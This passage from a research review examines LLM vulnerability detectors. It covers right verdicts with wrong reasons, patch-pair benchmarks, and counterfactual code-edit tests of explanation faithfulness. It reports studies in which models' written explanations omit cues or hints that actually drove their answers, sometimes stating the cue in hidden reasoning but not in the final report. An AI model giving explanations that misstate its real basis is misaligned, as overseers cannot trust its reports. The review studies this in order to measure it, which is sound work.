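When the prompt named the CWE type, the average fell less, from 62.0% to 47.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose. The Juliet programs have been public for years, so models may have seen the originals in training, which could explain some of the drop. The scores combine verdicts with reasons, so they don't show how many verdicts flipped.

One of the programs allocates an array of 100 numbers, frees it, and then prints its first element, which is a use-after-free. In the edited version, the array's size comes from a function call, `math_func1(100, 4, 4)`, which calculates 100 + 4 − 4. Llama-3.1-8B's explanation was that this function might return a huge or negative number and cause a buffer overflow. But the call always returns 100, and the actual vulnerability is the use-after-free. DeepSeek-V3's output described the program as allocating and freeing its memory properly,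 with no obvious vulnerability.

To classify such mistakes, two of the researchers read 200 wrong explanations from the ten models and agreed on twelve types:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Where the model looked | starting from the wrong part of the code |
| Understanding the code | losing track of data; misreading which paths can run; misreading logic inside a function; misreading how functions interact |
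| Drawing conclusions | ignoring counter-evidence, such as an existing check; treating a superficial feature as the cause; assuming something false about inputs or the environment; contradicting itself |
| Writing the text | inventing code that isn't there; building far-fetched attacks from weak clues; padding with generic remarks |

GPT-5 then sorted the remaining errors into these types, giving each error up to four labels. Most fell into the two middle groups, meaning the models misread real code or drew the wrong conclusion from it more often than they invented code. But a label such as "treating a superficial feature as the cause" describes the explanation's text, which may or may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

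### Models fine-tuned for the task

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, to detect vulnerabilities. They trained one version of each with SFT on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when given the reference explanation. A second version used ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The rejected outputs were written to fit the wrong label. A third used their own method, DAGVul, which makes the model write its reasoning as linked steps.

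The paper gives only reasoning-adjusted scores for these models, so they can't be compared directly with the models' detection scores. But the percentages fit a test set of 57 vulnerable and 57 patched functions, so the counts can be worked out. For example, the SFT version of Qwen3-8B had a recall of 85.96%, which is 49 of 57, and a precision of 51.58%, which is 49 of 95. The other 46 alarms were false positives, where the model reported a flaw that the developers had already fixed.

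| Model | Training | Real flaw named (of 57) | Fixed flaw still reported (of 57) | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none, prompted to reason step by step | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 47 | 47 | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAGVul | 33 | 3 (of 56) | 71.0% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | none, prompted to reason step by step | 19 (of 56) | 21 | 39.6% |
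| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | SFT | 29 | 24 | 52.7% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | ORPO | 27 | 24 | 50.0% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | DAGVul | 29 | 9 | 61.1% |

These counts also limit how often the fine-tuned models could have been right for a wrong reason. The SFT version of Qwen3-8B missed eight of the 57 real flaws, so at most eight of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts had a wrong reason. That is at most 14% of those verdicts, even if it called all 57 functions vulnerable. The limit is 18% for the ORPO version, 42% for DAGVul, and between 49% and 53% for the three Llama versions. The true rates could be far lower, because a model that missed a flaw may have labeled the function "safe".

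SFT improved Qwen3-8B on this measure, adding five correct reasons, but it also added 13 false alarms. The fine-tuned model reported the fixed flaw in 81% of patched functions, up from 58% before training. A model can evidently learn which flaws tend to occur in which kinds of code, and so explain the vulnerable versions correctly, without learning to check whether the flaw is still there. DAGVul named fewer real flaws but raised only three false alarms, compared with 46 for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. With so few functions, small differences in the table mean little, but the difference in false alarms is large.

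### Questions that the code can't settle

One objection to all these results is that the models may not have had enough information to find the right reason. Risse and colleagues sampled 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" from the three datasets above. Two of the researchers reviewed each function and found that only 151 contained the vulnerability. In all 151 cases, they needed information from outside the function to be sure. For instance, one TensorFlow function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if a caller passes zero, but its callers might never pass zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled "safe", the researchers could also invent a context that would make the function vulnerable.

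The `store_name` function has the same problem. Nothing in it limits `len`, but perhaps every caller does. Risse and colleagues set a strict standard, since a reviewer might reasonably want the check inside the function anyway. A model can also give a good reason without being certain. "This crashes if `num_splits` is zero" identifies the danger whether or not a caller ever passes zero. So missing context excuses many wrong verdicts, but fewer of the explanations that overlook the relevant line.

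*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how missing context can also make a sensible answer count as an error. In one real vulnerability, a function stores a message's length in a variable that can't hold values above about 64,000. A longer message makes the number wrap around, so the program reserves too little memory and the next copy overflows. The patch uses a larger type. Given only the patched function, GPT-4o warned that the memory request, made with `erealloc`, might fail and return nothing. An ordinary memory request could do that, but `erealloc` shuts the program down if it fails. GPT-4o couldn't have known this, and its answer counted as a false alarm.

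This time GPT-4o had access to `erealloc`, and it correctly labeled the vulnerable version "vulnerable". But it attributed the vulnerability to a loop that reads 12 bytes from a message without checking that the message is that long, and the rest of the program guarantees at least 12 bytes. This answer would get full credit on a test that scored only verdicts and none on a test that checked reasons. Neither score seems quite right, because a human reviewer with the same code might have raised the same concern.

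To reduce these problems, Li and colleagues built a test called CORRECT, which supplies an average of about 13,000 tokens of surrounding code with each function. If a model flags a patched function for an unrelated reason, they prompt it to set that concern aside and look again, up to four times. They count a false alarm only if the model eventually reports the flaw that the patch fixed. GPT-4o judged the reasons and was right in 91 of the 99 cases the researchers checked.

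The study tested 13 general models on 400 patch pairs without fine-tuning any of them to detect vulnerabilities. Without the extra code or the check on reasons, most models' accuracy was between 50% and 55%. With both, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. It gave the right answer for both versions in 37% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The new scoring alone can't explain the higher accuracy, since a detector that guessed its verdicts and reasons would get no more than about 50%.

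However, CORRECT gives the models a lot of help. The prompt describes the type of weakness to look for, marks the statements that might be involved, and instructs the model to analyze only those. A developer scanning new code has none of this information. Even with this help, the strongest models found and correctly explained only about half of the real flaws. Lu and colleagues also supplied surrounding code, though without the markings, and still found many wrong reasons. Missing context and crude scoring probably inflate the wrong-reason rates, but I see no sign that they account for most of the wrong reasons.

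### A wrong reason may be the real one

Lu and colleagues write that the wrong-reason verdicts stem from irrelevant or hallucinated logic, but they also raise the possibility of lucky guesses based on superficial patterns. An explanation that sets out the faulty logic behind its verdict is incorrect but faithful, while one made up to justify a guess is unfaithful. The judge can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the explanation with the reference.

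If Llama labeled the code "vulnerable" because it treated the return value of `math_func1` as dangerous, as its warning suggests, then replacing the call with the number 100 should change the verdict to "safe", even though the use-after-free is still there. If the verdict stays the same, the return value was probably not the reason for it.

Li and colleagues found some errors that seem to follow from the model's stated reasoning. They read 21 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged a patched function that a sister model, DeepSeek-V3, had correctly passed. In 19 of them, DeepSeek-R1 identified the patch but wrongly argued that it was inadequate, and its verdict matched that argument. In six of the 19, it first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. A fixed early guess would not easily explain these reversals, so the written reasoning may well have influenced the verdict.

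Correct reasons are just as ambiguous. When the SFT version of Qwen3-8B names a missing check in a vulnerable function and then reports the same flaw after developers have added the check, it may have overlooked the fix. In that case, its explanation is faithful to how it reached the verdict, even though it misread the code. Or it may be responding to something that both versions of the function share, such as the copy operation, and the missing check did not decide the verdict in either case.

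## How can edits to the code show what decided the verdict?

If an explanation reflects how a detector reached its verdict, removing the flaw it describes from the code should change that verdict. An experimenter can test this without looking inside the model, by editing the code and asking the detector for a new verdict.

### The test, step by step

1. Choose a function that the detector calls vulnerable, and write down exactly which flaw the explanation names.
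2. Make the smallest edit that removes that flaw and leaves everything else alone. This is the cited-flaw edit.
3. Make a control edit of similar size that leaves the flaw in place.
4. Compile and run all three versions, to confirm that the first edit removed the flaw and the second did not.
5. Give the detector each version in a fresh session with the same prompt, and record the new verdict and explanation.

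The fresh session matters because a model may repeat its earlier answer if that answer is still in its context. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also requires a fresh session for a related test, in which the model itself proposes the edit that would change its answer.

Suppose the explanation of `store_name` names the `memcpy` call. The experimenter adds one line above that call:

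| Version | Added line | Call with 10 bytes | Call with 200 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | saves the record | overflows `buf` |
| Cited-flaw edit | `if (len > sizeof buf) return;` | saves the record | returns early |
| Control edit | `if (src == NULL) return;` | saves the record | overflows `buf` |

An overflow doesn't always crash a program, so the experimenter should compile with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which halts a program that reads or writes outside a buffer.

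If the explanation names the harmless `strcpy` instead, there is no overflow to remove. The edit replaces the call with `char tag[8] = "user";`, and running the code can confirm only that the function still saves the same record. If the explanation is faithful, the verdict should still change, even though the code is just as dangerous.

### Flip rates

For a batch of n functions, the measure is the difference between two flip rates:

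F(cited) = verdicts that change after the cited-flaw edit / n

F(control) = verdicts that change after the control edit / n

D = F(cited) − F(control)

Here is an invented batch of 100 functions, all of which a detector first called vulnerable:

| | Control edit flips the verdict | Control edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited-flaw edit flips the verdict | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| Cited-flaw edit doesn't | 6 | 32 | 38 |
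| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

F(cited) is 62%, F(control) is 18%, and D is 44 percentage points. Only the functions where the two edits had different effects contribute to D, which is (50 − 6) / 100. With b = 50 and c = 6, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(56 − 19.36) / 100 ≈ 6 points,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 56 points. D is an average over the batch and doesn't identify which explanations are faithful. A detector with flip rates of 90% and 85% would look excellent without the control, but its D of 5 points would show that almost any edit changes its mind.

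Some verdicts would flip with no edit at all. If a detector called each of many functions vulnerable on 60% of runs, and the batch included only those it called vulnerable the first time, 40% of them would come back "safe" on a second run. This effect is known as regression to the mean. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, encountered it when they prompted general models to audit C and C++ functions. They had planned to use flip rates to explain some of their results, but decided against it when neutral changes to the prompt produced similar rates. They had set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to minimise randomness, so experiments at that setting still need a control.

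Repeated runs also help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit to the prompt. It counts a claimed effect as real if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changes by at most 15. An experimenter could run a vulnerability detector 20 times on each version of the code and apply the same thresholds, leaving the cases in between undecided.

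### When the explanation changes too

The new explanation is evidence as well. After the length check goes into `store_name`, there are four possible outcomes:

| New verdict | New explanation | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| safe | mentions the check, or names no flaw | the missing check decided the first verdict |
| safe | still claims that nothing limits `len` | the verdict responded to the edit and the explanation didn't |
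| vulnerable | still claims that nothing limits `len` | the detector overlooked the check, or never depended on it |
| vulnerable | names a different flaw | the other flaw was enough by itself, or the detector found a new reason for a fixed verdict |

In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six general models that answer questions about images, none of them fine-tuned for vulnerability detection. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. The researchers edited the picture to give the racket a solid surface, and the model repeated its answer and still cited the strings. Across the benchmark, the models' answers fitted the edited picture 58% to 71% of the time after a first edit, while their explanations fitted it 46% to 62% of the time, and every model did worse on explanations. So a model can update its answer and still cite evidence that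 the edit removed, as in the second row.

The last row is the most informative. With the length check in place, `store_name` no longer has an overflow. Suppose the detector still returns "vulnerable", now with the explanation that `strcpy` may overflow `tag`. The experimenter then replaces the `strcpy` call, and the detector returns "vulnerable" again, with the explanation that `save_record` might mishandle its input. Each explanation agrees with its verdict, so a developer who saw only one of them would not notice a problem. But since the verdict stays the same while the explanations change, it probably depends on something the edits didn't affect, such as the general look of the function or the detector's tendency to answer "vulnerable".

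If editing both calls had changed the verdict, the conclusion would be milder, because either call alone might have been enough to trigger "vulnerable". To find out, the experimenter tests a version with only the `strcpy` call replaced. If the verdict on that version is still "vulnerable", and it changes to "safe" only when both calls are edited, the first explanation named a real cause but left out another.

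According to Ding and colleagues, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen needn't change its answer when the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them. Code needs more care, because removing the only real flaw changes the correct verdict. A detector that still labels the code vulnerable is then wrong, whatever the edit shows about its explanation.

### Why the official patch is a different test

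The developers' own fix can serve as the edit if the explanation names the flaw they fixed and the patch does nothing else. Otherwise, the patch tests something other than the explanation.

Suppose the explanation for a "vulnerable" verdict names `strcpy`, and the patch adds a length check but leaves `strcpy` in place. If the explanation is faithful, the verdict should stay "vulnerable", which a benchmark of patch pairs would mark as an error. If the detector switches to "safe", the benchmark gives it full credit, even though the explanation has failed because the code it named is still there. Results on patch pairs therefore measure whether a detector notices fixes, and they are evidence about faithfulness only when the explanation cites the flaw that the patch fixes.

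### How an edit can mislead

The simplest problem is that the code may contain a second real flaw. If `save_record` did mishandle its input, "vulnerable" would still be the right answer after the first repair, and experimenters would learn little about the explanation from that verdict. They can reduce this risk by starting from small programs whose flaws they know.

Careless deletion can also create a flaw. Deleting the `memcpy` line stops the overflow, but `save_record` then reads uninitialized memory, and reads past the end of `buf` when `len` exceeds 64. Even harmless deletions can leave code that no programmer would write. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a model that predicts whether a code change will slow a program down. Replacing a return value with the nonsensical `await 5` could flip the prediction just because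 the model had never seen such code, which would wrongly suggest that the original return value had decided the prediction.

The edit also changes the function's length and may make the code look patched. A detector could learn that an `if` followed by an early `return` tends to appear in fixed code, regardless of what the `if` tests. A stricter control would add `if (len > 4096) return;`, which is worded almost the same as the real fix but still lets 200 bytes overflow the buffer. If this also flips the verdict, the detector is responding to the presence of a check rather than its adequacy. The explanation "nothing checks `len`" might still be faithful in that case, because it would describe what the detector responded to.

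Finally, the edit may fail. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), 87.9% of 141 automatic picture edits checked by hand were correct. At that rate, a perfectly faithful detector would change its verdict in only about 88% of cases. The same study used a control in which the editing software rebuilt the picture without removing anything. If a language model writes the code edits, the equivalent control is to have it rewrite the function without changing what the function does.

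### Renaming variables and adding dead code

Editing code without changing what it does can show that a verdict depends on something no sound explanation would mention. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) used such edits to test CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, three small models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. These models return a score without an explanation. CodeBERT gave one function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After the researchers renamed the function's variables, the probability fell to 23%.

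They chose the new names carefully. For a vulnerable function, they took names that were common in safe training examples, and vice versa. In other tests they inserted dead code, which never runs, containing calls to functions that were common in the opposite class. The table gives F1 scores on two datasets:

| Edit | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
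| None | 61% | 36% | 63% | 38% |
| Random new names | 61% | 32% | 63% | 36% |
| Five commonest names from the opposite class | 52% | 21% | 52% | 18% |
| Random dead code | 61% | 35% | 62% | 36% |
| Dead code with calls from the opposite class | 52% | 10% | 34% | 11% |

Random edits did little damage and targeted ones did a lot, so a randomly chosen control edit may be too weak. If an edit to the cited flaw adds words that are common in safe code, those words could flip the verdict by themselves. The control edit should add similar words, as the 4,096-byte check does.

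Rahman and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence, with a method called CausalVul. They trained a classifier on two inputs. The first, r, is the model's usual representation of the function. The second, m, captures the surface features of a different function that has the same label and similar names, so that the classifier learns to get its information about names from m. To judge a new function, CausalVul keeps r but averages over the surface features of K = 40 functions picked at random:

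P(y | do(x)) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(y | r, mₖ).

Here y is the verdict, and do(x) means that the estimate isolates the effect of the code x from the naming habits that usually accompany it. Averaging tends to cancel out the names' contribution. The best version raised UniXcoder's F1, averaged over three training runs, from 35% to 57% on Devign code with misleading calls. When the functions had both misleading names and misleading calls, F1 rose only from 22% to 31%, so the model kept much of its dependence on names and calls.

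### Planting a misleading cue

An experimenter can also test an explanation by adding something that ought not to matter, rather than removing what the explanation names. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. As Mayne and colleagues describe it, the experimenter adds a cue to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is X. If the model switches to X and its explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation is unfaithful.

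For `store_name`, the cue could be a false comment above the `memcpy` call that reads "len is at most 64, checked above". Anyone reading the function can see that it has no such check. If the verdict changes to "safe" and the explanation is "the length is bounded before the copy", the explanation repeats the comment's claim as if the check were in the code. An explanation that attributed the claim to the comment would at least show the developer where to look.

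Liu and Gao planted false claims of this kind, though in notes from a static analyser placed beside the code. They compared each false note with a true one about the same operation, so the presence of a note couldn't account for the difference. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances that a check existed. False alarms about fixed functions instead helped the model. It correctly cleared 79% of those functions, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and it found one. Models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. A test that planted only false alarms would therefore make a detector look more careful than it is.

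Other cues don't describe the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight prompted models that a function came from either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly the same share of vulnerabilities in both cases, but it called 12 vulnerable functions "safe" only with the senior author and 15 only with the junior one. Experimenters need to count individual changes in verdict, because these can cancel out in the overall detection rate. Models also often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. The study limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to mention any influence from the author's job title.

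Outside security, studies differ widely on how often the same model acknowledges the hints it uses. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Differences in how the hints were worded and how acknowledgments were counted may explain much of the gap between the two R1 figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same kinds of hints as Chen and colleagues but words them differently, for instance by giving the professor credentials, so its results aren't directly comparable with theirs either.

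The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model. The model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer in 55.4% of them, and left it out of both in only 11.8%. A detector that writes a long trace and then a short report for the developer could do the same, so experimenters should score the two texts separately.

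*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, a model reached the hinted answer by reading "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the reasoning supported the answer. This is a fair defence of the text's causal role, but it does little to defend the text as an explanation, because a reader would never learn why the model had read the phrase so oddly.

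Cue tests also work only if the model is misled by the cue. Anthropic retired its version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because newer models were largely no longer misled. The results with variable names suggest that small fine-tuned detectors may still be easy to mislead.

### Letting an observer predict the verdict

Edited code also suits the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues. The observer would see `store_name`, the model's verdict on it and several edited versions, then predict the model's verdict on each edited version, first without the explanation and then with it.

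The choice of edits largely determines what such a test can detect. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing one factor at a time, making incoherent edits, and straying so far from the original that the observer has to guess what else the model knows. They used real records instead, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. With code, there is also the difficulty that an observer who knows C will expect "safe" after the length check is added, with or without an explanation. The informative edits are therefore those where the explanation and knowledge of C lead to different predictions. If the explanation names `strcpy`, an observer relying on it would expect "vulnerable" after the length check is added and "safe" after the `strcpy` call is replaced, while one relying on knowledge of C would expect the reverse.

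*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the same worry about human observers, who may rely on what they know of the world and ignore the explanation. Mayne and colleagues controlled for this by swapping each explanation for one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Observers made 30% to 36% fewer errors with the model's own explanations, depending on the model family, and 28% to 33% fewer with the borrowed ones. The advantage was consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply by defending the same answer. If a student detector is trained on a teacher's explanations, its explanations should be compared with the teacher's. If the teacher's work just as well, the student's carry no special information about the student.

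Randomness also limits the score. Qwen3-32B's answers varied from run to run, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question could have removed only 78% of the errors. Its explanations removed 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

### Earlier searches for the deciding code

Before detectors wrote explanations, researchers looked for the code that decided a verdict by searching for a small edit that flipped it. Cito and colleagues did this at Facebook with models fine-tuned to review code changes, for example for performance problems or unsafe flows of data. Their method blanks out a few words and has a language model fill in natural replacements until the prediction changes. They count an edit as an explanation only if the prediction changes, the right answer changes too, and the edited code still looks natural. Replacing the harmless `strcpy` wouldn't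 change the right answer, so if it flipped the prediction, they would treat the flip as a weakness in the model. But that flip is the evidence required to test faithfulness, because it shows that the verdict depended on the `strcpy`.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, built CFExplainer for detectors that read code as a graph, with statements as points and the flow of data and control as connections. It looks for the fewest connections whose removal changes the verdict, by minimising

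L = α × P(original verdict) + (1 − α) × (distance from the original graph),

where α sets the balance between flipping the verdict and keeping the change small. Their "probability of necessity" is the share of cases in which removing the highlighted connections flips the verdict. That is F(cited) without a control, and cutting connections may also leave a graph that no real program would produce. For one of the four detectors, the highlighted code included a line that the developers later changed in 61% of cases, but on average only 14% of the highlighted lines were such lines.

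In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues question whether deleting highlighted code and measuring the drop in the detector's accuracy is a good way to judge an explanation. They prefer to steer a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs in search of crashes, towards the highlighted lines to see whether a flaw is there. Fuzzing is the better test of whether an explanation is correct, but deletion comes closer to testing whether it is faithful, because it measures the detector's response.

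Searching for the smallest edit that flips the verdict could complement editing the flaw that the explanation cites. If the explanation cites `memcpy` but the smallest such edit is renaming `tag`, the explanation has left out something that affected the verdict.

### Did the detector use its own explanation?

Ding and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but they take a pass to show only that the edits they tried exposed no inconsistency. A pass is more convincing when the batch of functions is varied. A detector that had learned to flag every `memcpy` as the flaw would do well on functions where the flaw is an unchecked copy, but badly once the batch included functions where the copy is safe and the flaw is elsewhere.

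However, edits to the code cannot show whether the explanation's text helped produce the verdict. Suppose two detectors each write a trace before giving a verdict. The first writes "nothing limits `len`" and derives its verdict from those words. The second detects the unchecked copy and classifies the code as "vulnerable" before writing the trace, but has separately learned to write the same sentence. If an experimenter adds the length check, both will describe it and return "safe". They would have the same flip rates, and their explanations would help an observer equally. Both explanations describe the cause accurately, but only the first detector's is causally faithful. To tell the detectors apart, an experimenter has to change the trace while keeping the code the same.

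## Do fine-tuned models change their verdict when the flaw has been fixed?

A security patch removes a known flaw and, ideally, changes nothing else. A detector that called the function vulnerable because of that flaw should therefore call the patched version safe. But fine-tuned detectors flag patched functions almost as often as the vulnerable originals, and training them to write out their reasoning first has helped little.

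### Two kinds of safe code

Huang and colleagues built a framework called TrapEval to examine what detectors learn from fine-tuning. They merged three public collections of C and C++ code and drew two datasets from them, both with the same vulnerable functions. The safe examples are patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions with no known flaw in the other. If functions that parse network packets are vulnerable more often than functions that print menus, a model could score well on the dataset with unrelated functions just by recognising packet parsing. This shortcut doesn't work on the dataset with patched functions, because a patched function has the same subject as the original.

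They fine-tuned five models on each dataset: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They trained one version of each model to return only a verdict, and used label-conditioned rationales to train another to write a reasoning trace first. They then tested all 20 detectors on held-out functions from both datasets.

Their tables give each detector's recall and its false-positive rate (the share of safe functions it flags). Subtracting one from the other shows how well it tells the two groups apart:

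gap = recall − false-positive rate.

On complete patch pairs, the gap has a simple meaning. Pairs that get the same verdict twice cancel out, which leaves the share of pairs where the verdict changes in the right direction minus the share where it changes in the wrong one. A detector that tosses a coin has a gap of about zero, and so does one that flags everything. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with gaps calculated before rounding:

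| Safe code in training | Reasoning | Safe code in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patched | no | patched | 77.7% | 67.6% | 10.0 |
| patched | no | unrelated | 82.5% | 83.0% | −0.6 |
| patched | yes | patched | 59.8% | 54.0% | 5.9 |
| patched | yes | unrelated | 61.0% | 56.4% | 4.6 |
| unrelated | no | patched | 97.0% | 94.4% | 2.6 |
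| unrelated | no | unrelated | 85.0% | 23.7% | 61.3 |
| unrelated | yes | patched | 69.4% | 64.6% | 4.8 |
| unrelated | yes | unrelated | 67.2% | 30.2% | 37.1 |

Llama trained on unrelated code without reasoning looked like a good detector when the test also used unrelated code, but on patch pairs its gap fell from 61.3 points to 2.6. Its F1 score on the patch pairs was still 72%, but about 56% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would also score about 72%.

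Training on patch pairs raised the gap to 10 points, but that model then flagged 83% of unrelated safe functions. It had apparently learned something about how fixed functions differ from their originals, but nothing that identifies ordinary safe code. It may have learned to recognise features typical of fixes, which many ordinary functions lack, but Huang and colleagues didn't test for this.

The rates above 90% may partly reflect memorized training data. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so this model should catch a similar share of them in both tests, but it caught 85% in one and 97% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, many vulnerable functions in the patch-pair test would also have been in the model's training data. A model that had memorized a function as vulnerable would probably flag a patched copy that differs by one line.

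Wrong labels can't explain gaps this small. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of the labels in their three sources are accurate. If only half of the pairs contained a real flaw and a real fix, a perfect detector would change its verdict on those pairs and keep the same verdict on the rest, which would produce a gap of 50 points.

### Reasoning mostly made the models flag less

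Huang and colleagues report that training with reasoning greatly reduced false alarms on patched code. For Llama trained on unrelated code, the false-positive rate fell from 94.38% to 64.60%, or almost 30 points. But recall fell by almost 28 points, from 96.98% to 69.41%, so the gap grew only from 2.6 points to 4.8. The other models followed a similar pattern. Here are the gaps on patch pairs, in percentage points:

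| Model | Trained on patch pairs, no reasoning | Trained on patch pairs, reasoning | Trained on unrelated code, no reasoning | Trained on unrelated code, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The table omits DeepSeek-LLM-7B because its results with reasoning look unreliable. The versions trained on patch pairs and on unrelated code have the same published recall, 46.31%, and nearly the same false-positive rate. (This is the source of the fall from 73% to 46% mentioned earlier. Qwen3-8B's recall fell from 72% to 49%, so the point about missed vulnerabilities doesn't depend on those rows.)

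For models trained on patch pairs, reasoning made the gap smaller every time. For models trained on unrelated code, it added at most 2.4 points, and even that may be an artefact of how close the original rates were to 100%. Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for this. It treats a detector as giving each function a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. If the scores for vulnerable and patched functions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

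d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For Llama trained on unrelated code, d′ was 0.29 without reasoning and 0.13 with it. That corresponds to ranking a random vulnerable function above a random patched one 58% and 54% of the time. By this measure, reasoning made all four models in the table worse at telling the versions apart, whichever dataset they had trained on. The bell curves are an assumption, but neither calculation gives reasoning credit for much more than raising the threshold.

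Fine-tuning also changed how often Qwen3-8B flagged functions more than how well it told vulnerable and patched versions apart. Before fine-tuning, the model could already write reasoning, and it flagged 28% of vulnerable functions and 25% of patched ones. After fine-tuning with reasoning on patch pairs, it flagged 49% and 43%. Its F1 rose from 38% to 54%, while the gap between the two flagging rates grew only from 3.4 to 6.4 percentage points.

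### Harmless edits and larger patches

Huang and colleagues also made seven edits to each test function that didn't change what it does. They renamed its parameters, renamed the function itself, and added unreachable code, comments, extra spaces, line breaks or an unused second function. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without reasoning. For those trained with reasoning, it mostly fell by no more than about one point, and in a few cases it rose slightly. The researchers consider the second group more robust, but random guessing would also produce a stable F1.

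The size of the patch mattered more. Using new training and test sets made up entirely of complete pairs, they grouped the test pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity score that compares two programs' wording, syntax and flow of data. In the most similar group, with scores above 0.95, many pairs differ by only a condition or two. The least similar group, with scores from 0.75 to 0.80, has only about 124 pairs. The gaps for three of the models were:

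| Model | Reasoning | Most similar pairs | Least similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 7.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | no | 9.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 7.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 4.3 | 8.1 |

Across individual pairs, the correlation between similarity and performance was weak but statistically significant for all five models without reasoning, ranging from −0.03 to −0.07. For models with reasoning, it was indistinguishable from zero. Huang and colleagues warn that this may be a *floor effect*, so it doesn't show that reasoning stopped the models from relying on how much text a patch changes. The models with reasoning had low recall and scored around 50% F1 at every patch size, which left little room for a correlation to show. The researchers add that small patches are harder for anyone to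 judge, including human experts.

The gaps support their caution. The models did slightly worse on nearly identical pairs and much worse on the larger patches. If they had learned from reasoning to find the decisive line, they should have gained most on the nearly identical pairs.

### What the mistaken explanations got wrong

For each wrong verdict from a model trained with reasoning, Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.5-plus, compare the explanation with the teacher's and summarise the mistake. Qwen3.5-plus then sorted a sample of 3,000 summaries into eight types of mistake and assigned each failure to one type.

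| Type of failure | Example | Especially common in |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | overlooking an early return | false alarms |
| Library behaviour | assuming that a safe library call is unsafe | false alarms |
| Missing context | ignoring a check that the caller makes | |
| Data types and arithmetic | confusing signed and unsigned numbers | |
| Weakness definitions | treating a security flaw as an ordinary bug, or the reverse | missed vulnerabilities |
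| Concurrency and object lifetimes | missing a use-after-free when ownership of memory changes | missed vulnerabilities |
| Trust in inputs | treating network data as already checked | |
| Invented code | describing a call that isn't there | |

When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated code and tested on patch pairs, misread control flow accounted for 32% of its false alarms but only 6% of its missed vulnerabilities. Many fixes consist of a new check and an early return, so a model that failed to account for the patch would be expected to make this mistake.

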